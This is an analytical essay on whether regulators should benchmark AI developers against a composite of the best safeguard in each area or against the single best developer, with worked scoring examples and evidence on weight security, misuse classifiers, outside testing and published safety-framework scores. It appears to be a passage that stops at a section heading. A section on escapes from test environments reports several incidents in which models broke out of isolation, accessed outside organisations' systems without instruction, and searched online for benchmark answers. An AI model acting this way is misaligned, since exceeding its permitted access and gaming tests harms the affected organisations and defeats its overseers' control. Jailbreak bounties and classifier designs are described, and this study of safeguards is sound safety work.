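# Safeguard-by-Safeguard or Whole-Developer Benchmarks for Frontier AI Safety

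## The two standards and what each would require

Safeguard-by-safeguard and whole-developer benchmarks are two ways of judging one AI company's safety measures against those of its competitors. Regulators and auditors often rely on such comparisons because they have no absolute measure of whether a company does enough. The two benchmarks set different requirements when competitors are good at different things. For example, one company may protect its models best against theft, another may have the best filters against dangerous requests, and a third may give outside testers the most access. A safeguard-by-safeguard, or composite, standard would require a company that trails all three to match the best performance any company has reached in each area, a combination that perhaps no existing company has. A whole-developer standard would require it to match the one company with the best overall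 record.

The question arises because AI rules and company policies already refer to what peers do, mostly in loose wording. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the Code of Practice, a voluntary way for makers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its glossary defines "best practice" by what is "accepted amongst providers" as best at assessing and mitigating risk. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to describe how they approach "industry-consensus best practices". In OpenAI's *Updating our preparedness framework*, the company reserves the option to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) includes commitments that apply only where Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the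 same. Under such wording, a rival's safeguards might be "comparable" because each one is as good as its counterpart, or because the package as a whole is about as good.

The ambiguity matters because no company is best at everything. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies. Anthropic came first overall and in five of six domains, but OpenAI led in risk assessment. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written for the organisation SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve companies' published safety policies and found that none had adopted all the strongest provisions. A hypothetical company that had adopted them all would score 54%, which they call the "peer ceiling", while the best real company scored 34%. The peer ceiling is in effect a composite standard, but Stelling and colleagues use it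 as evidence that companies could score higher and do not propose it as a legal requirement. Few people have written about the choice between the two standards for AI, so a regulator's or company's position mostly has to be inferred from what it does.

### Developers, safety frameworks and three safeguard areas

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California defines it as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The EU's presumption starts lower, at 10²⁵ operations, but the experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. In a group this small, one firm's unusual strength can set the best score in an area on its own.

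A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, and sixteen promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Most policies have an if-then structure. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as enabling a novice to make a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and commits to stronger protections once a model has it. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues caution that written commitments may not reflect what a company does, so a ranking of frameworks is only indirect evidence about companies'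 actual safeguards.

A safeguard area is one kind of protection that an assessor can compare across developers. Three will serve as examples.

The first is weight security, which protects a model's weights from theft by an outside hacker, an employee or the model itself. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. The European Commission's chapter lists typical measures, such as a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption, background checks on staff who could reach them, and outside security reviews. Anthropic (2026) describes a rule that more than one person must authorise access to the weights and that the access is temporary.

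A misuse classifier screens requests to a model, or the model's answers, for dangerous use. In the design Anthropic set out in October 2024, fast classifiers check the user's request and then score the answer as the model writes it, so the system can intervene before the answer is finished. Slower classifiers check the text more thoroughly without delaying the user. In one arrangement, a model that is cheap to run scans everything and passes whatever looks suspicious to a stronger model. How well such a system works depends largely on how hard it is to trick, and attackers keep looking for new ways to trick it.

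Third-party evaluation access covers what outside testers may see, test and publish. Testers learn more if they can study a version of the model with most of its protections removed, read its written reasoning, and have enough time than if they have only the public product. The European Commission's chapter provides for all of this where appropriate, and treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Except in exceptional cases, it also bars developers from delaying publication of outside testers' findings about a model already on the market by more than 30 business days.

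Two terms from British workplace safety law describe how a regulator can turn such comparisons into duties. The first, "relevant good practice", means the measures that the regulator accepts as the normal way to control a given risk. It is a central idea in *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The second, "gross disproportion", is the test under which a firm must adopt a safety measure unless its cost far outweighs the risk it removes. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces this test to a 1949 court judgment.

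### The definitions and a worked example

Suppose an assessor gives developer i a score s(i,j) in safeguard area j, with a higher score for better protection, and gives each area a positive weight w(j) for its importance. (These weights have nothing to do with the weights of a model.) A developer's total is the sum, over all areas, of w(j) × s(i,j). Then:

**Whole-developer standard** = maxᵢ [ Σⱼ w(j) × s(i,j) ]

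**Composite standard** = Σⱼ [ w(j) × maxᵢ s(i,j) ]

The formulas use the same two operations in a different order. For the whole-developer standard, the assessor adds up each company's scores and then picks the largest total. For the composite, the assessor picks the largest score in each area and then adds those up.

The composite standard is always at least as high as the whole-developer standard. The composite uses the best score in each area, so no developer can score above it in any area. When the scores are multiplied by the area weights and added up, every developer's total is therefore at or below the composite. This includes the highest total, which is the whole-developer standard.

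If developer k has the largest total, the gap between the two standards is the weighted sum of k's shortfalls from the best score in each area. No shortfall can be negative, so the two standards are equal only when some developer has the best score, or ties for it, in every area.

An invented example makes this concrete. Four developers have scores out of ten, and every area has a weight of one.

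| Developer | Weight security | Misuse classifiers | Evaluation access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 4 | 18 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 5 | 20 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 9 | 19 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Best in each area | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |

B has the highest total score, 20, which sets the whole-developer standard. The composite standard is 27. B falls 7 points short of the composite because it trails A by 3 points in weight security and C by 4 in evaluation access. D scores 9, far below both standards.

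Computer scientists use the same pair of benchmarks for solvers, programs that tackle hard computational problems. In *ASlib* (2015), a library for testing methods that choose a solver for each problem, the "single best solver" is the one with the best overall performance on a set of problems. The "virtual best solver" is a hypothetical program that matches the best real solver on each problem. According to *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), a survey of the field, the gap between them indicates the most that anyone could gain by choosing well, and the gains can be large where the solvers' strengths are complementary. Somebody who has all the solvers on one computer can choose a solver for each problem, and the best selection methods have closed between 25% and 96% of the gap. A lagging AI developer can't switch between other developers' safeguards in this way. It would have to build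 A's security, B's classifiers and C's openness inside one organisation, and calculating a combined benchmark doesn't show that this is possible.

The composite also depends on how the assessor divides the areas. If the assessor merges misuse classifiers and evaluation access into one area and adds the two scores, A has 9 in the merged area, B has 14, C has 15 and D has 6. The best scores are then A's 9 for weight security and C's 15 for the merged area, so the composite falls from 27 to 24 even though no company has changed anything. Merging weight security with evaluation access instead would lower it to 22, and merging all three areas would lower it to 20, the same as the whole-developer standard. The whole-developer standard stays at 20 throughout because regrouping a company's scores does not change their sum.

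In general, splitting safeguard areas can raise the composite but never lower it, and merging them has the opposite effect. Anyone who wants a tougher composite can therefore get one by dividing the areas more finely. This is a weakness because there is no natural list of safeguard areas. Stelling and colleagues score companies on 65 criteria grouped into four dimensions, while the Future of Life Institute uses 37 indicators in six domains. A composite of the best score on each of the 65 criteria will be at least as high as one built from the best score in each of the four dimensions, and probably higher.

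The whole-developer standard has the opposite weakness, since it depends heavily on how the areas are weighted. If weight security counts double in the example, A's total becomes 27, B's 26 and C's 23, so A replaces B as the best developer. Companies required to resemble the best developer would then need to resemble one with strong security and mediocre classifiers, rather than strong classifiers and mediocre security. The composite's total also changes, from 27 to 36, but it still requires a 9 in each of the three areas. Disputes over weighting are hard to avoid. The Future of Life Institute left the weighting to each reviewer's discretion, and reviewers who agree on all the facts could still disagree about which company is best.

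### Profile match and total match

"As good as the best developer" can mean two things for a laggard such as D. Under a profile match, D must equal B in every area, with 6 in weight security, 9 in misuse classifiers and 5 in evaluation access. Under a total match, D must reach B's total of 20, with any mix of scores across the areas. The next table shows how many points each developer would have to add under each standard if it kept its existing strengths.

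| Developer | Composite (9, 9, 9) | Profile match (6, 9, 5) | Total match (20 in any mix) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 18 | 11 | 11 |

A developer that meets the composite also meets the profile match, and one that meets the profile match also meets the total match, but the reverse is not true in either case. For example, A needs only two more points to match B's total but five to match B's profile, because a profile match doesn't let A's lead in weight security offset its weaker classifiers.

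D needs 11 more points under either standard, because it trails B in every area, but a total match lets D choose where to gain them. D could go to 9, 9 and 2, which would leave outside testers with as little access as they have now. It could also go to 3, 9 and 8, with excellent classifiers and weights that are as easy to steal as before. The second mix should worry a regulator, because a thief can run a stolen copy without the classifiers. A total match treats a point in one area as a full substitute for a point in another, which is plainly wrong where one safeguard depends on another.

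The profile match avoids that problem but is somewhat arbitrary. It lets D stop at 6 in weight security only because B happens to be mediocre there, although A has shown that 9 is possible. Unlike the total match, it also needs a tie-break. If C had one more point, B and C would both have 20, and D would face quite different targets depending on which of them the regulator named.

### Copying a measure or matching its result

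A requirement to match B's level in misuse classifiers could mean that D must install the same kind of system. It could also mean that D only has to make dangerous use as difficult as B has made it, by any method D prefers, such as training its model to refuse more firmly or limiting its riskiest functions to vetted users.

In a talk on *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos of SaferAI draws the same distinction between standards that prescribe means and standards that set goals. He describes the Code as very much focused on outcomes, though its treatment of weight security mixes the two. The European Commission's chapter attaches a specific measure to each security objective. A company may depart from a listed measure, for instance because its digital infrastructure is different, but it must then use an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify the choice in its report to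 the EU's AI Office. British inspectors work in a similar way, under guidelines that HSE (2025) has been reviewing. A firm that wants to control a risk by some method other than good practice has to make the case to HSE that the risk will be no greater than it would be under good practice.

Whether a standard requires copying measures or only matching results matters more for the composite than for the whole-developer standard. If a profile match requires copying, all the measures come from one company, where they already work together. A composite draws its measures from several companies with different products and infrastructure, and nobody may ever have run them together. Requiring only matching results removes much of that difficulty, since D can look for its own way to score a 9 in each area.

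But results are harder to check than measures. An inspector can see whether a company encrypts its model weights, but can only estimate how long those weights would withstand a determined and well-funded attacker, and an attack that nobody noticed leaves no record. This is one reason published comparisons lean towards measures. Stelling and colleagues state that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so their peer ceiling is the score of a company that has copied its peers' best written provisions. That score does not measure the level of protection such a company would achieve.

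### A standard for laggards or for everybody

A laggard is a developer whose safeguards fall short of the standard under discussion, so who counts as a laggard depends on the standard. All four developers in the example are laggards under the composite, including B, the best of them. Either form of the whole-developer standard leaves only A, C and D as laggards.

A regulator who wants to bind only the companies at the bottom therefore needs a trigger as well as a target. Suppose the trigger is a total below half of the best developer's. The rule then applies only to D, which has 9 points against a threshold of 10. If the target is the composite, D must rise from last place to 27 points, overtaking every other company, while B may stay at 20. Even the milder whole-developer target of 20 would require D to overtake A and C, which the rule does not bind.

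If all four developers must meet the profile match and the regulator repeats the comparison every year, the whole-developer standard becomes the composite in the third year, as long as no company gives up a strength it already has. In the first year, every developer rises to at least 6, 9 and 5. A keeps its 9 in weight security, so it now has 9, 9 and 5, while C has 6, 9 and 9. C is now the best developer with 24 points, so in the second year every developer must reach at least 6, 9 and 9. That takes A to 9, 9 and 9. In the third year, the others must match A, whose scores are the same as the composite.

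Whatever the starting scores, a profile match that applies to every company and that the regulator keeps renewing always ends at the composite, as long as companies keep their strengths and can manage each step. The process can stop only when all the companies have the same scores, and by then those are the best scores that any company had in each area at the start. A total match does not push companies toward the composite, because A, C and D each rise to 20 and the standard stays where it was. Neither does a profile match that binds only D, since D stops at 6, 9 and 5 and B has no reason to move.

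## Who leads in weight security, misuse classifiers and outside evaluation

The worked example gave every developer a known score in every area, but nobody has such scores for the real companies. The evidence that their strengths differ is better in some areas than in others. OpenAI has the best-documented record of letting outsiders test its models before release, although Anthropic ranks first overall. In weight security, outsiders can't tell who leads. In misuse classifiers, Anthropic and OpenAI both have some evidence in their favour, but it doesn't show whose classifiers are harder to get past.

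Most of the comparable evidence comes from the grading sheets that the Future of Life Institute prepared for its reviewers. The sheets cover one flagship model per company, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. Their information ends on 3 June 2026, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since. The Institute could not check companies' claims, so it assumed that official reports were truthful. Four of the nine companies (xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not return its questionnaire. A blank may therefore mean that a company does nothing, or only that it has not disclosed what it does.

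### Weight security

The developer with the best weight security is the one that could stop the most capable attacker from stealing its weights. RAND, an American research organisation, has a five-level scale for this, running from defences that stop amateurs to defences that stop the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. Ranking companies would be easy if each one published its level and an outside auditor had confirmed it.

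What companies publish is harder to compare. One of the Institute's reviewers credited Google DeepMind with using RAND's levels soundly in its safety framework, but the framework doesn't prove that the company has reached those levels. Anthropic uses its own scale and concluded that Opus 4.7 needs protections at least as strong as ASL-3, a level that covers both misuse and theft of the weights. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's security is stronger or weaker than DeepMind's unless both companies take the same test.

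The Future of Life Institute did not try to rank companies on weight security. It says it cannot assess what they spend on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it, so it looks instead at how they assess their models' cybersecurity risks. That is a poor substitute, since a company could measure its model's hacking skills carefully and still keep the weights on a badly protected server.

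Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, give a partial view of a company's security. xAI's programme covers ordinary security problems such as faulty logins and exposed data. xAI reported that in the spring of 2025, about 10% of its rewards fell in the top band of $7,500 to $20,000, and it usually fixed problems within about three weeks. Yet xAI came seventh of the nine companies in the index. It may be better at security than at other things, or it may publish more about this one programme. The figures are little help in judging whether xAI could protect its weights from an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

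Some companies also invite outside firms to attack their systems. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced a plan for researchers from Cathedral, a security company, to use OpenAI's own models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's defences. Even a full list of findings would be hard to interpret, because finding fifty flaws could mean that the defences were weak or that the search was thorough.

Illinois's SB 315 may provide better evidence. Starting in 2028 at the earliest, the law will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have met their obligations under their safety frameworks. The auditor will see unredacted documents, while the public will get a summary and a redacted report. Companies will probably redact the security details first, with good reason, because a precise account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief.

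A regulator relying on public evidence currently cannot identify the company whose weight security a lagging developer should match. This is a problem for both a composite standard and a profile match. Even if everyone agreed on the best developer overall, its weight security would be just as uncertain.

### Misuse classifiers

The best misuse classifier stops the largest share of dangerous requests from determined attackers while blocking very few harmless ones. A comparison needs both figures, because a classifier that blocked every question about biology would stop would-be bioterrorists but also make the model unusable for biologists. The comparison also needs to cover each kind of danger separately, since a classifier that works well for biology may be weak on hacking.

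Outsiders can learn more about misuse classifiers than about weight security, because anyone with access to a product can attack its filters. Several companies pay people to find ways past them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic runs a private programme that pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many questions. From April to June 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find one method that worked on GPT-5.5 for all five of the company's biology questions. Google's programme pays up to $20,000 for a wider range of AI flaws. xAI's programme excludes model behaviour, and the Institute found no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

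Meta is harder to place because the Institute's summary credits it with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks, while the grading sheet describes its programme as limited to privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data. The sheet adds that Meta had not updated the programme since releasing Muse Spark.

A bounty is evidence that a company is willing to have its safeguards attacked, but neither the bounty nor the size of the prize indicates whether the safeguards work. Knowing how many people tried, for how long, and how many succeeded would help in judging that. Anthropic and OpenAI both require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements, so the public learns these details only if the company publishes them.

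Some outside organisations have tested safeguards more directly. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the UK government's AI Security Institute prototype versions of its safeguards and information that ordinary attackers lack, including the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. A safeguard that withstands testers with this information deserves more trust than one that withstands only testers without it. Meta had the data company Scale AI test how well Muse Spark resists harmful requests, and another firm, Handshake AI, test whether jailbreaks work on it.

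Meta also makes the strongest claim about what its safeguards achieve. It concluded that Muse Spark without protections reaches its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and that the protections reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". But Meta set the threshold and made the judgment itself, and one of the Institute's reviewers considered Meta's safety framework inadequate on these risks.

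Standard benchmarks are fairer because they test several companies' models on the same questions. Anthropic has the highest grade in the part of the index that uses them, a B−, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a C. This is weak evidence about classifiers, though, because the grade also reflects privacy, watermarking, past incidents and military work, and a benchmark score combines the effects of a model's own training and any filters around it. Some reviewers thought passing these tests showed little more than "basic functionality".

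Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest visible evidence, mainly because both have asked outsiders to attack their biology safeguards. To rank the two, someone would have to give the same attackers the same questions and equal time with each product, and count the harmless requests each one blocked.

### Third-party evaluation access

Companies disclose more about outside testing than about the other two areas. The best arrangement would give independent experts enough time and deep access, let them start early, and let them publish their findings without asking permission. The Future of Life Institute asked companies about nearly all of these conditions. The table shows what it recorded for the four companies that reported the most.

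| | Anthropic (Opus 4.7) | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside organisations named | 1 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Longest continuous access | Not stated | 2 to 3 weeks | 2 to 3 weeks | Not stated |
| Deepest access | Pre-release versions, with full written reasoning | Model without filters or training to refuse, with written reasoning on request | Model with filters switched off | Model without filters or training to refuse |
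| Who publishes pre-release findings | Testers, after company review; company also summarises | Testers, with company approval; company also summarises | Company, in its own summary | Not stated |
| Testing finished before broad internal use | Not stated | No | Not stated | Yes |

Of the other five companies, Z.ai told the Institute that it had commissioned no such testing. The Institute found no public mention of any at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, and no details in xAI's documentation for its model.

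Meta named the most organisations, but its count of eight is misleading because several, including the consultancy Deloitte, worked on biosecurity in a broad sense, which included helping Meta design tests and interpret results. OpenAI's five were the British and American government institutes, which have no financial ties to it; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; SecureBio, which works on biological risks; and the cybersecurity firm Irregular. Anthropic named only the British institute, which tested Opus 4.7 for hacking ability and for signs of misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour its developer did not intend. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had a "minimal external footprint".

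OpenAI and Meta went furthest in removing protections, since they gave testers a version of the model that wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind switched off the filters around the model, but that alone would not remove its refusal training. But DeepMind says it doesn't log or keep testers' prompts or the model's answers unless the testers agree to share them. OpenAI offers something similar on request, but can't always provide it before release.

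Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind gave any tester more than three weeks of continuous access. That is 15 working days, while the European Commission's suggested minimum is 20. If the two figures measure the same thing, a lagging developer could match the apparent leader in this area and still give outside testers too little time. The composite and whole-developer standards both have this limit because they can't require more than some company already does.

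Companies keep a good deal of control over what becomes public. Testers may publish freely about an OpenAI model if they test the released version, but they need OpenAI's approval to publish what they found before release. OpenAI also has the final say over its system card, the document it publishes about each model's risks. Some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private. Google DeepMind also has the final say over its model cards. It pays testers for their time and says that payment never depends on their conclusions.

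OpenAI does worst on timing. Its outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely, so any danger from internal use had already begun. According to the index's grading sheet, Meta's tests finished before broad internal use. That entry conflicts with the index's discussion of results, which describes OpenAI as the only company to have disclosed this timing. If the entry is right, Meta, which ranks fourth overall, does better on timing than the top two companies.

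OpenAI is still the most plausible leader in evaluation access because it uses both government and private testers, gives them deep access and makes fairly detailed disclosures. Its lead in the index's risk assessment domain is narrow, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all receiving a C+. That domain also covers the companies' internal tests. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks, while another praised Anthropic's tests for autonomous research and scheming. None of the nine companies had an independent expert check the quality of its internal evaluations.

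Different developers lead in different parts of evaluation access. An assessor who treated it as one area when building a composite benchmark would copy OpenAI's practices. If the assessor split it up, they would combine OpenAI's range of testers with Meta's timing and Google DeepMind's handling of testers' data.

### Moonshot's cuts to hacking skills

A developer can also stand out on a safeguard outside these three areas. Moonshot, a Beijing company that the Future of Life Institute did not grade, released Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model in October 2026. Weight security and classifiers are of little use once anyone can download the weights, so the most durable protection is to keep dangerous skills out of the model.

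Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material included. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

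The cuts roughly doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they cancelled only about a sixth of the increase in score from K3 to K3.1 Pro, which was almost 48 points with the cuts and would have been 57 without them. The model Moonshot released is slightly worse at hacking than a close competitor but far better than its predecessor.

Moonshot deserves credit for measuring what the safeguard achieved, because results with and without the filtering are much more informative than a statement that a company filters its data. According to the Institute's grading sheet, Anthropic also experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's hacking skills during training. An assessor would have to decide whether this kind of filtering counts as a separate safeguard area. If it does, a composite standard might require closed developers to match Moonshot even though they have other ways to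 stop misuse.

### Escapes from test environments

Several incidents in 2026 showed that a high rank doesn't prove that a safeguard works. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes one that occurred when the company tested its models' hacking ability with some safeguards reduced. The models got past the controls that should have isolated them. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and, without being told to, into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

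Similarly, one of Anthropic's recent models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report. Constantin notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also escaped a test environment in August and searched online for a benchmark's answers.

OpenAI tried more than once to fix the problem. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out plans to secure the company's research environments and expand its monitoring. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had also paused frontier training. On 20 September, another research model got out of a restricted training environment. The mechanism for stopping it failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*,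 and the company paused training of its most powerful models.

By November OpenAI had published more specific measures in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the job. Staff can also order a halt, after which a research job's model output must stop within 35 seconds. Further checks apply when employees start using a model and again when the public does.

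The 35-second limit is useful for comparing companies because an inspector could test it in a drill. However, it covers only the time after somebody gives the order, so it depends on somebody noticing the problem first. OpenAI treats stronger proof as a goal it has yet to reach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The paper describes full safety cases, detailed arguments from evidence that a risk is under control, as something OpenAI is "building towards".

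These incidents don't show that OpenAI and Anthropic are worse at containment than their rivals. Both companies disclosed what happened, and a developer that runs fewer hacking tests or watches its models less closely may have a clean record for that reason alone. The OpenAI models at Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards, so their escape isn't evidence about the misuse classifiers on OpenAI's public products. It is more relevant to weight security, which includes preventing a model from stealing its own weights, because the models broke into parts of the company's internal systems.

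The leaders' containment failures weaken the case for treating a top ranking as proof of adequate protection. Anthropic and OpenAI hold the first two places in the index, which stopped accepting new evidence in June. Its grades depend heavily on whether companies have policies and tests and whether they publish them. A lower-ranked company that copied the leaders' containment as it stood that summer would have adopted safeguards that failed.

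The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough. Bot Mutiny quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, as saying that the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", which is close to the three areas compared here. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission could open formal investigations as early as December, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. An investigation could give officials internal information about these two companies that public rankings lack.

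The table below sets out who appears to lead in each area. "Open" means that the evidence above doesn't settle the matter.

| Area | Apparent leader | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Open | Companies describe levels and plans on different scales | Open |
| Misuse classifiers | Open; Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest visible evidence | Both pay outsiders to attack their biology safeguards, but no common test compares them | Low |
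| Evaluation access: range of testers and depth | OpenAI | Two government institutes and three specialist organisations tested GPT-5.5, with refusal training removed | Moderate for June 2026, lower for newer models |
| Evaluation access: testing before internal use | Meta | Outside tests of Muse Spark finished before broad internal use | Low, because the index is inconsistent on this point |
| Removing hacking material from training | Moonshot, among open-weight models | Score of 81% instead of 90.5% on its in-house test | Low |
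| Containment of models under test | Open | OpenAI has published specific measures; models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot got out of test environments | Open |

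## How far apart the two standards lie on published scores

Nobody has scored developers' actual safeguards in enough detail to calculate either standard. The closest substitute is SaferAI's scores for what developers promise in writing. On those scores, the whole-developer standard is 34% and the composite is 54%. This 20-point gap depends heavily on method. It shrinks to about 3 points if the assessor compares companies on four broad headings instead of 65 narrow ones, and it almost disappears in the Future of Life Institute's index, which compares companies in six domains.

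### SaferAI's scores for twelve safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues based their 65 criteria mostly on the way industries such as nuclear power and aviation manage risk. The criteria fall into four dimensions that each count for a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company looks for dangers.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and which test results would trigger stronger protections.
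- Risk treatment covers the protections themselves, including weight security and safeguards against misuse.
- Risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them.

A company gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. It scores higher for detailed commitments than for vague ones, and higher for "we will" than for "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

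The team counted only what was in the frameworks. An earlier SaferAI rating had also used research papers and reports on individual models, but that could favour companies that publish a lot. A paper may also describe something a company tried once and then dropped.

The table shows the scores of the five highest-scoring companies, the median of all twelve, and the peer ceiling. The peer ceiling combines the best score on each criterion, using the same weights.

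| | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Median of twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

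Governance accounts for a third of the gap between Anthropic's overall score and the peer ceiling. Anthropic has the highest governance score, 49%, but the ceiling is 75% because different companies have written down different parts of a good system. Anthropic has an executive responsible for its policy, while OpenAI has a group that advises its leaders on risk. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a risk committee of senior managers. Microsoft names the executives who own each risk, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills.

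These figures come from the study's latest version, from 2026. Earlier versions put the ceiling at 52% and 51%. Even the latest version is out of date for Anthropic, the top-scoring company, because it scores version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced that version with a substantially different one on 24 February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

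Anthropic's February policy revision could change which company ranks first. It dropped the company's promise to pause development unilaterally if its protections fell short. SaferAI's criterion on pausing counts for 3.25% of the total, and Anthropic had scored 50% on it. If that fell to 10% and nothing else changed, Anthropic would lose 1.3 points and OpenAI would narrowly take the lead. But the new policy might score better elsewhere, for instance because it has a section on outside review of the company's risk reports. The whole policy would need to be rescored to determine the new ranking.

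### Finer areas and more companies widen the gap

The simplest composite averages the highest company score in each of the four dimensions. OpenAI leads the first two with 32% and 28%, and Anthropic leads the other two with 41% and 49%. The composite is 37.5%, only about 3 points above Anthropic's overall score.

The study also divides the dimensions into 13 sub-areas, such as decision-making, audit and culture within governance. A composite of the best company score in each sub-area reaches about 43%. Five companies supply those scores, with Meta ahead on modelling how harm could come about and G42 ahead on audit. A composite of the best scores on the 65 individual criteria reaches 54%.

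Adding a company to the comparison can also raise the composite, if that company scores best on at least one safeguard, but can never lower it. The table shows both effects, calculated from the study's published scores. The whole-developer standard is 34% in every row.

| Areas compared | Companies compared | Composite | Points above Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 dimensions | All twelve | 37.5% | 3 |
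| 13 sub-areas | All twelve | 43% | 9 |
| 65 criteria | Anthropic and OpenAI | 43% | 9 |
| 65 criteria | Those two, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | 48% | 14 |
| 65 criteria | All twelve | 54% | 20 |

The fourth row covers the five companies that Stelling and colleagues considered most advanced in AI capabilities when they wrote. Companies outside that group score highest on 16 of the 65 criteria, which adds about 6 points to the ceiling. One of them, Cohere, comes last overall with 8%, but it has the clearest written process for deciding which risks are most likely and most severe, and scores 75% on that criterion. A strict composite would therefore require Anthropic to match Cohere on that criterion.

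That may be sensible. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the most advanced developers could learn from the others. They also offer the less flattering explanation that companies with weaker models face less pressure to carry out their promises and can make ambitious ones more easily. A regulator who suspects the latter is true might limit the comparison to companies whose models are about as capable as the laggard's, which would lower the composite from 54% to about 48%.

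G42 needs separate treatment because SaferAI helped write its framework, as the study discloses. G42 alone has the top score on three criteria, including the one for a management risk committee. Leaving G42 out would lower the ceiling by only about 1.5 points, so this connection explains very little of the gap.

#### What the gap means for a laggard

Suppose a regulator required OpenAI and Meta to catch up with either Anthropic or the composite, and each kept its existing strengths. The next table shows how many percentage points each would have to add to its overall score.

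| Requirement | OpenAI, now 33% | Meta, now 21% |
|---|---|---|
| Total match with Anthropic | 1 | 13 |
| Profile match with Anthropic on 4 dimensions | 4 | 15 |
| Composite of 4 dimensions | 4 | 16 |
| Profile match with Anthropic on 65 criteria | 10 | 19 |
| Composite of 65 criteria | 21 | 33 |

For both companies, a profile match on 65 criteria would be harder to achieve than a composite of four dimensions, even though the composite is the stricter standard when both use the same areas. How finely the regulator divides the areas can therefore matter more than which standard it picks. A rule that required a laggard to match "the best developer" would be quite demanding if inspectors checked each criterion separately.

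Only the total match avoids this problem. OpenAI would need one more point, and it could find that point anywhere in its framework.

#### The three safeguard areas

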